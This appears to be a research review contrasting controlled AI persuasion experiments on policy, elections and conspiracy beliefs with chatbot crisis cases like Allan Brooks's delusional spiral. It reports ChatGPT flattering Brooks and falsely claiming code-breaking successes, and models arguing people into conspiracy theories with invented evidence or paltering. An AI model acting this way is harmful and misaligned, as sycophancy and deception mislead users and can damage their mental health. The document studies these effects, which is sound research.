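# Controlled AI persuasion experiments compared with real-world chatbot crisis cases

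## Two kinds of evidence about chatbot influence

Conversations with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT can change what people believe and do. Evidence of this influence comes mainly from experiments and crisis cases. In the experiments, volunteers answer questions before and after talking to a chatbot. Journalists, lawyers, clinicians and a few research groups document the crisis cases, which include suicides, violent acts and delusional episodes in which chatbot conversations played, or allegedly played, a part. The two kinds of evidence give such different impressions of how strong the influence is that they may not concern the same thing.

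*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical experiment. Paid online volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved them about 14 points towards the position it argued for, and about 2 points of that shift remained five to ten months later.

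The case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from outside Toronto, is typical of chatbot crises. In May 2025, he asked ChatGPT about the number pi. The New York Times obtained his chat history, and its account, republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, describes 300 hours of conversation over 21 days, during which he came to believe he had found mathematics that could take down the internet. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he has since left his job to help run a support group for people with similar experiences and is suing OpenAI.

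### How an experiment measures influence

The 14 points come from a randomized experiment. Software in the Hackenburg study randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. The last group is the control, needed because ratings can drift between the two times people are asked, and because having any conversation might change them. Because assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including traits that weren't measured. If their ratings then differ by more than chance would produce, the persuasive conversation is the reason.

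The average effect is the treated group's mean outcome minus the control group's. It is measured in percentage points, both on 0–100 scales and for yes-or-no outcomes, where one point means one per cent of participants. For example, among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the different groups of human persuaders.

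Studies that use different scales often report Cohen's d instead. This is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. If the standard deviation were 28 points, a 14-point effect would be a d of 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Chance affects every such estimate, and a confidence interval expresses how much. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval is most useful when an effect is small. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. This interval excludes zero, so some of the effect probably lasted. The human persuaders' remaining effect was 0.4 points, with an interval from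 −1.1 to 1.9, which is compatible with no effect. Durability, the share of the immediate effect that can still be measured later, was about a seventh for the AI.

The same average effect can be spread across people in different ways. The mean shift is 14 points if everyone moves 14 points, but also if a third of the group moves 42 points and the rest do not move.

### Arguing against people and agreeing with them

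Participants who started out opposed to a position heard the AI argue for it, which is called counter-attitudinal persuasion. Much of what ChatGPT did with Brooks was instead validation, which means affirming a view or plan that the user brought to the conversation. When he remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful".

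Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and validate users whether or not the validation is deserved. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) traces it to training, since developers tune chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The worry is that a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns more confident and gets affirmed again. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's confidence in a false belief grows through this feedback loop.

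The experiments' standard measure, a 100-point scale, is poorly suited to capturing the effects of validation. Someone who starts at 90 can rise only 10 points, no matter how much more certain or ready to act they become. A small shift could therefore mean either that agreement is harmless or that the person had little room left to move up the scale.

### Persuasion and manipulation

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" as an umbrella term for influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in principle resist. Their definitions cover output likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, do or prefer, so they also include validation. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents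 information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making.

They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while also shaming the client's body. It is also hard to maintain in both kinds of evidence about chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI persuaders to provide information, which sounds like rational persuasion, yet inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly failed to notice the difference. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT offered arguments and wrote real code, but it also misrepresented its results by reporting code-breaking successes that had never happened.

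Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), substantially revised in March 2026, sorts most accounts into three families and finds counterexamples to each:

- Manipulation bypasses reason, perhaps by staying hidden. This fits subliminal advertising but misses nagging and guilt trips, which the target notices perfectly well.
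- Manipulation is trickery that leaves someone with a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. This fits Iago's treatment of Othello and struggles with peer pressure.
- Manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. This picks up the nagging and the peer pressure, though most philosophers who defend it claim only that some manipulation works this way.

Many of these accounts assume that a manipulator intends to manipulate, which makes them hard to apply to chatbots. The simulated sycophantic chatbot that Chandra and colleagues study only validates what the user has just said. It has no goal of convincing the user of anything, and the false certainty emerges from the exchange. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate axes, so a system can have an incentive to change people without having a plan to do so. *Manipulation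 and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the designer's intention might count as the system's own, and also that foreseeable harm could stand in for intent, as it does in negligence law.

For comparing experiments with case files, the most workable definition of manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. This definition depends on the means of influence, which a transcript shows far better than the motive. However, it can count accidental influence as manipulation, which some philosophers would reject.

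*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also divides harm into two kinds. Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, while outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interests. Experimenters can count manipulative tactics in a conversation, but they can only use mild stand-ins for bad outcomes, because inducing real harm in participants would be indefensible. Case files, by contrast, begin with a bad outcome that has already happened.

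### Forward from a cause, back from an outcome

Statisticians describe that difference in starting point as one between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) separates these two questions, which people tend to conflate in ordinary talk about causes. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates them with a headache. Ann has a headache and wonders whether aspirin would help, which is a question about the effects of a cause. If she has already taken aspirin and feels better, she may wonder whether the aspirin was the reason, and that is a question about the cause of an effect.

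A randomized trial answers the first question directly. The second is stranger because the events are already known. Ann took the aspirin and her headache went away, but nobody can observe what would have happened if she had not taken it.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who take aspirin lose their headache within half an hour, against 30 of every 100 who take nothing. The average effect is 30 percentage points. Ann is one of the 60 who took aspirin and recovered. At most 30 of these 60 would have recovered anyway, so aspirin cured at least half of them. (In general the lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it, here 2.) But aspirin might also have cured all 60 while prolonging the headaches of 30 other people who would have recovered without it. The trial cannot rule this out, so the probability that aspirin cured Ann is between 50%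 and 100%, and enrolling more people will not narrow the range. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the general point that even the best possible data on the effects of causes leave an interval of uncertainty about the individual case. Dawid and Musio add that measuring more about the person can narrow the interval, though rarely to a single value.

Dawid and Musio describe a lawsuit that raised both questions. More than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. They had to show general causation (that Lipitor can cause diabetes) and then specific causation (that it caused their diabetes). The court held that they had not established general causation for doses up to 40 mg, left the question open for 80 mg, and found specific causation unproven in both of the test cases it examined closely.

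In this scheme, the experiment with the 14-minute conversations addresses a question about the effects of a cause. It estimates the mean change that a certain kind of conversation produces in a recruited sample of 4,055 people who had signed up for online studies. It does not show what happened to any one of them, or what would happen to people who would never sign up.

A crisis file starts from a bad outcome and traces the events before it, with no comparison group. This leaves two gaps in the evidence. The first, as with Ann, is that we don't know what would have happened to the person without the chatbot. In Brooks's case, the professionals disagree even about what did happen. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His therapist did not consider him psychotic or clinically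 delusional, and Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, rejects the cannabis explanation.

The selection of cases also limits this evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. This is a sensible way to study what delusional conversations look like, but the sample cannot show how often they occur, or how often equally flattering conversations end without serious harm. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of the behaviours they counted also occur in non-delusional chats.

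A case file can still be useful causal evidence, because a complete transcript fixes the order of events. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real and got reassurance each time. His belief collapsed after a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, put the chance of its being true near zero. That sequence makes it more plausible that ChatGPT's replies sustained the belief, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Experiments measure average effects without individual histories, and no conversion exists between points of agreement with a policy and a lost career.

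### Candidate explanations

If the gap in apparent strength is real, at least five differences between the experiments and the crisis cases could explain it.

- Exposure dose, meaning how much conversation a person has had, whether one counts it in messages, minutes, sessions or weeks. Brooks's 300 hours come to well over a thousand conversations of 14 minutes.
- Relationship. The persuaders and participants in the Hackenburg study were strangers. Brooks had confided in ChatGPT during his divorce, trusted it, and gave it a name, Lawrence. All 19 users in the Moore study expressed friendship or romantic interest towards their chatbot.
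- Personalization, the adapting of replies to what the system knows about the individual, from a profile or from earlier conversations. A few months before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had given ChatGPT the ability to draw on a user's past chats.
- Self-selection. Experimental volunteers choose to take part, but the researchers then choose the topic and the partner, and cap the length. Brooks chose all of these for himself, and people who keep going for hundreds of hours may have differed from other users before they typed a word.
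- Direction of influence, that is, whether the chatbot opposes the user or affirms them. Even in one transcript this can be hard to settle. The theory of numbers began with Brooks, while the claim to have broken the world's encryption, and the advice to warn the authorities, came from ChatGPT.

All five factors were present at once during Brooks's three weeks, so we can't separate their effects using his transcript. An experimenter can try to vary them one at a time.

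## Experiments that change belief in conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory explains events as the secret work of powerful plotters, and its believers are notoriously hard to dissuade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested how hard in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in September 2024. Among the beliefs that experimenters have tried to change with chatbots, conspiracy theories are some of the closest to those in the crisis cases, although a theory that millions of people share is still very different from a private delusion that grows over weeks of chat.

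### Talking believers down

Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible, along with the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, summarized the theory in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis left out anyone whose initial rating was below 50.

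The experiment then randomly assigned people to one of two groups. In the treatment group, the model received the person's evidence and rating and was instructed to persuade them out of the belief. In the control group, it discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs make better pets than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The three rounds of messages took 8.4 minutes on average, and people then rated the same sentence again.

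In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). The effect was 12.3 points in the second study, which had more participants and slightly different wording. The "20%" in most accounts of this work is relative to initial belief. Treated participants lost 21% of their initial belief in the first study and 19% in the second, while control participants lost 1% and 3%. Someone who starts at 80 and loses a fifth ends at 64, still above the midpoint. In the first study, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of controls. The conversation therefore led about one in four believers to doubt the theory, and most of the rest still believed it but with less confidence.

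The effect also lasted, with no measurable recovery in belief when the researchers followed up with the first study's participants after 10 days and again after two months. About 14% of people did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points. In the policy conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, by contrast, about a seventh of the shift survived. Costello and colleagues think their participants had properly considered the arguments, which tends to produce lasting change. The subject may matter too, since people keep hearing new arguments about a current policy question and probably hear few about the moon landing.

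Belief also fell in theories that participants had not discussed. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group was still 2.5 points below its starting level. Treated participants also said they were more likely to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory. Their willingness to join a protest supporting it did not clearly change, but was already low.

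A few participants (1.2%) named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The AI did not measurably reduce belief in these. This is only a weak sign that people were responding to evidence and not just deferring to a machine, because the interval around the estimate is more than 90 points wide.

### Errors in the published data

In June 2026, Science issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while a journal looks into them. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* lists two problems. The article and the analysis code had applied the participant screening criteria inconsistently, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers had reported both problems to the journal themselves and supplied a corrected analysis. They said its results matched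 the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

The 29 September 2026 update to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* contains the corrected data. The screened samples are now 748 people in the first study (previously 774) and 1,346 in the second. The primary analyses cover 2,044 people with complete ratings, compared with the 2,190 given in the original abstract. The revised abstract still reports a reduction of about 20% that persisted for two months. The exact figures from the 2024 article, including the 16.8 and 12.3 points, predate the correction and may change slightly. *Science* does not appear to have published its own correction by early December 2026, but one may be coming, since the archive mentions replacement supplementary materials.

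Experiments beyond this dataset also support the basic finding. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The original team has also found the effect repeatedly in new samples.

### Why the conversations work

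The same three researchers varied the conversation in *Just the facts* (2025), an experiment with eight treatment arms and 1,297 participants. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, asked people to debate it, kept its messages concise, or had it offer factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

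That is good evidence that the content of the arguments matters, because the experiment randomized who got the version without counterevidence. However, the arms averaged at most about 160 people each, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between the versions that did work. *Just the facts* also reports that only reasoning-based tactics statistically accounted for belief change. This is weaker evidence, because nobody randomized which tactics the AI used within a conversation.

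In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025) found that debunking also worked on participants who thought a human was writing to them. Rand told Nieman Lab in 2024 that debunking worked just as well when the team instructed the AI to drop its polite rapport-building and present the facts. If he is right, a friendly relationship isn't necessary for a shift of this size. It could still be necessary for larger shifts, which an eight-minute conversation can't test.

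In the next two experiments, however, reading a list of facts reduced belief much less than talking to an AI did. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who held conspiracy beliefs within days of two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked to an AI that tried to debunk their theory, some read a list of 15 fact-checked points about the event, and a control group debated cats and dogs with the AI. In both experiments, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points relative to the control group. It also lowered belief more than the list did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment, which implies that the list lowered belief by only about a point.

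After the Trump shooting, the AI had hardly any evidence to use. It relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories, and more on urging caution, asking open questions and recommending credible sources. It still changed people's beliefs by 7 points. Plausibly, the AI persuades people by answering the particular reasons they give, and when hard facts are missing, it can do so by pointing out how little anyone knows. But a conversation differs from a list in other ways, including how much attention it demands, and the experiments did not separate the effects of these differences.

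Evidence that the doubt carried over to later events is weaker. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, people from the debunking group were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers looked for a similar effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church and found none.

### How far entrenched believers move

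The 2024 article ends with the claim that "even the deepest of rabbit holes may have an exit". Most of the evidence for this comes from participants' ratings of how important the theory was to their understanding of the world. The effect shrank as importance rose, but belief among people who gave the highest rating still fell by 5.8 points more than among comparable controls. The interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4 points, so the true effect for this group could be close to zero or close to the average. Among people in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, belief in the theory fell by about 9 points.

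Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the study's public transcripts and came to a less hopeful view in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*. They report that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a theory. Some treated the AI as gullible: "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others decided that liberals had programmed it, and some lost their temper. One said, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses."

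Wardle and colleagues, who also doubt that randomized trials alone can explain persuasion, suggest that such conversations might have strengthened some people's beliefs. This is possible, but quotations can't establish it, because someone can argue furiously for ten minutes and privately end up less sure. Their article also doesn't count how many people resisted or compare them with a control group. However, an average fall of 6 points could occur even if most of the group didn't change their beliefs at all and a minority changed theirs a lot.

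The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The trial supports a modest average effect among survey-takers who call a theory extremely important to them, and the transcripts show that some of those people resisted throughout. Neither supports the stronger claim that the method works on the most deeply committed believers. Costello and colleagues say that nobody has tested it on people who are active in conspiracy groups or events.

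Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder case, because they are old and often tied to identity. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested debunking conversations on them in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Rand reports in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* that belief fell substantially relative to two control conditions among 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory, and that people who had viewed Jews unfavourably became more favourable. Rand concludes that factual correction weakens belief even in deeply rooted theories. But people who agree with an antisemitic statement in a survey may not have organised their lives around it. An article on Brewminate warns that the believers who pose the greatest social problem may be immune to correction. It also reports that people soften their beliefs after reflecting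 on them, with or without a chatbot. The 2024 design would not measure some of that softening, because participants wrote out their evidence before giving the first rating.

People can also resist persuasion by leaving the conversation. In the Trump experiment, 32 people in the debunking group quit before the end, compared with 3 in the cats-and-dogs group and none in the group that read the list. The debunking group was twice as large as each of the others, but that explains only a little of the difference. Those who quit had not believed more strongly than those who stayed, and Costello and colleagues counted them as unmoved when calculating the 7-point effect. People may be more likely to leave outside an experiment, where nobody pays them to stay in a conversation that contradicts them.

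*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) covers a debunking chatbot that researchers put on a public website, where people came to it on their own. The site drew more than 30,000 visitors in about four months, most of whom left without finishing a conversation. Of those who finished and shared their data, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change, and 17% ended more certain. The site had no control group and attracted some trolls, so the chatbot may not have caused the increase in certainty among the 17%. The visitors were also mostly Democrats and unusually well educated, so they are a poor guide to believers in general.

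### Arguing people into a theory

All of these experiments used AI to move people towards the accepted account of events, so they don't show whether it worked because that account was true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 participants across four studies to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. Only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 could take part. In three of the four studies, the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side.

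| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

These are changes in belief from before the conversation to after it. There was no control group because beliefs had barely changed in the control groups of earlier, similar experiments. With GPT-4o, the typical conversation lasted under six minutes. The newer models changed people's beliefs more, but their conversations were also longer, so the difference may not be due to better arguing.

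The 13.6-point shift in the first row equals 1.19 standard deviations, well past the conventional threshold for a large effect. Much of that size comes from how participants were selected. They all started between 25 and 75, which kept the standard deviation to only about 11 points. The same shift would give a much smaller standardized effect in a group with more varied starting beliefs.

The average changes in belief were similar, but the individual changes were distributed differently. In the first study, 16% of the people whom the AI argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. Arguing for a theory more often produced a small increase in belief, though for a few people the increase was large. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails (supposed chemical sprays from aircraft) to control behaviour, and was 99%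 confident after talking to the standard GPT-4o.

In the first two studies, people liked the misleading AI better. They rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer, and found it less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because participants had picked theories they half believed, so the AI that argued for the theory affirmed their judgement. This condition therefore includes some validation, which ordinary debunking lacks. Even so, the affirming conversations with GPT-4o moved belief no further on average than the opposing ones, at least among people who started near the middle of the scale.

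When the researchers told GPT-4o that it must use accurate and truthful arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two thirds, while its debunking stayed about as effective. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory at all, and these often turned into debunking. In the rest, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, largely by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, it stressed suggestive facts and left out their context. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch this. Paltering also casts some doubt on the idea that giving people facts is the opposite of manipulating them.

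Claude shifted people's beliefs further than Gemini did, even though fact-checks rated about 41% of Claude's claims for the theories as false, compared with 89% of Gemini's, so outright lying was not obviously more effective. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last study, mostly ignored the instruction to promote conspiracy theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. All four were among the most advanced models when the study ran, so the differences probably reflect their developers' choices more than the models' capability.

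The effect on what people said they would post publicly was much weaker. In the last study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to post it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by about 9 points, which could have been chance, and Gemini's effect was smaller still. People may be more careful about what they endorse publicly than about what they privately half believe. No one posted anything, so these results reflect only stated intentions.

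People who trusted AI more tended to shift further whichever side it argued. Frequent AI users shifted less, which is weak evidence against the idea that exposure alone makes people easier to persuade, although frequent users surely differ from other people in many ways.

After the AI tried to persuade participants of a conspiracy theory, they all learned that it might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims in a second conversation. In the first study, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The chemtrails participant's belief fell from 99% to 10%. Allan Brooks also stopped believing in his mathematical discovery after a second chatbot contradicted the first, but that took three weeks, and he had to ask the second chatbot himself. Participants received their correction within minutes because leaving them misled would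 have been wrong. The beliefs debunked in 2024 stayed lower for two months, but these experiments could not measure how long a belief would last if an AI had argued someone into it and nobody corrected it.

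## Experiments on political opinions and charitable giving

Policy opinions are easier to study than conspiracy theories in one respect, because there is no accepted answer to steer people back to afterwards. Researchers can have an AI argue for either side and measure months later how much of the change remains. Three large research programmes have done this since 2024. Some of the same researchers have also tested whether people will sign real petitions or donate real money after talking to an AI.

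### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest programme, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them of it. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect across the versions the researchers tested was 9.4 points. Part of this came from conversation itself, since reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, while talking to it moved them by about 9.

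The researchers then looked for whatever made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains alongside the effect without each change:

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | +1.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models only) | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |
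| Information about the individual user | 8.5 | +0.4 |

The gain from computing power is estimated from a trend line across models of different sizes, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.1 points. The trend was not clear among commercial models. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. They differed in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves.

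The researchers also did their own post-training, in which they trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener. The chatbot then generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the older version of GPT-4o. Someone without a leading company's resources could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot.

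Personalization added only 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The models received people's initial ratings and reasons, and in some versions also their age, politics and similar details. A chatbot can learn much more from months of conversation, which these experiments did not test.

Some instructions that depended on understanding the listener also worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. These were to draw out people's views before arguing, and to fit its arguments to their moral values. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, but made it less accurate. An automated check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the model more persuasive, though, since another model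 persuaded people no better when the researchers told it to fabricate information.

The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive features. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. Almost 30% of the AI's claims in them were inaccurate.

### Conversations before three elections

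Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for either one leading candidate or the rival. The conversations lasted roughly six to eight minutes and took place before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

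On a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other, the two groups ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7), 10.0 in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). These figures measure the distance between two groups that the AI pulled in opposite directions, so they should not be compared directly with the 9.4 points from the British experiments. If both chatbots were equally effective, each moved people by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland.

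Even the American effect is substantial by the standards of political campaigns. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris AI, the share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points, and among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI, Donald Trump's share rose by 1.4 points. Political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The comparison somewhat favours the AI, since participants stated their intentions straight after the conversation, before they could forget it.

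Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who heard the case for legalization were 22.7 points more supportive afterward than those who heard the case against (17.0 to 28.5). Among 99 strong opponents, the AI raised support by 14.8 points relative to a control group (6.0 to 23.7). People had presumably heard much less about this measure than about Trump and Harris, which may be why their views changed more, although the experiments did not vary how familiar the subject was.

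### AI against skilled human persuaders

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether any human could be as persuasive as AI. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were writing to a human or an AI. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes, and most had time to prepare.

| Persuader | Preparation | Effect relative to control (points, 95% interval) |
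|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |

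The AI's effect was 13.9 points in the first two experiments, and 12.9 in the conversations that the researchers later followed up. The AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1), even though they included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual human's estimated effect was clearly higher than the AI's average.

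An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found no such advantage. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants in total, including one in which GPT-4 used people's personal data when debating them. The difference between AI and human persuaders was practically zero (0.02 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d).

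This is compatible with the later result. The review's search ended in May 2025, and seven of its 12 comparisons tested a single written message instead of a conversation, several of them written by versions of GPT-3. The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model or format. Hölbling and colleagues tried to identify what caused the variation, but 12 comparisons are too few to determine that.

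Newer models also outperformed campaign advertising in a direct comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. One issue was whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Talking to an AI raised the share of supporters by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a short video of a human advocate. A similar experiment with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

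### Why the number of claims may matter

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could make so many checkable claims (statements, such as statistics, that someone could look up) in a few minutes. In the 2025 experiments, instructions that led a model to make more of these claims also shifted opinions more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim (0.23 to 0.38).

When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two groups of voters shrank from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland.

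In the most direct test, Hackenburg and colleagues cut the AI's messages to about 55 words and made it wait 92 seconds before sending each one. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). Its effect then matched that of the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Participants also felt they had learned less and that the arguments were weaker. Their sense of being understood fell about half as much.

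So speed and length matter, at least together. It is less certain that the claims themselves matter, because a short, slow message differs from a long, fast one in many ways besides the number of claims. The debaters' results also fit the theory poorly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that the debaters ended up making four or five. Yet they were as persuasive as a slowed-down AI that made about 12. They may have chosen better arguments, or expressed them better.

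Chen and colleagues found another exception. The instruction to use facts and evidence, which they borrowed from the 2025 experiments, worked no better overall than a plain instruction to persuade. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

If quantity does matter, it may be because each claim adds a little weight, or because a long list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. In that case the influence would largely bypass their reasoning, and a stream of individually true facts could be manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

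### How long the effects last

A month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, as Hackenburg and colleagues report.

The evidence from the American election is weaker. Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later and estimated that about a third of each person's immediate change remained (23% to 44%). This analysis tracks individual changes rather than comparing the randomized groups, so it can't rule out that some people were changing their minds for other reasons. Lin and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. When they compared the randomized groups at the follow-up, the gap in candidate preference was 26% of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero.

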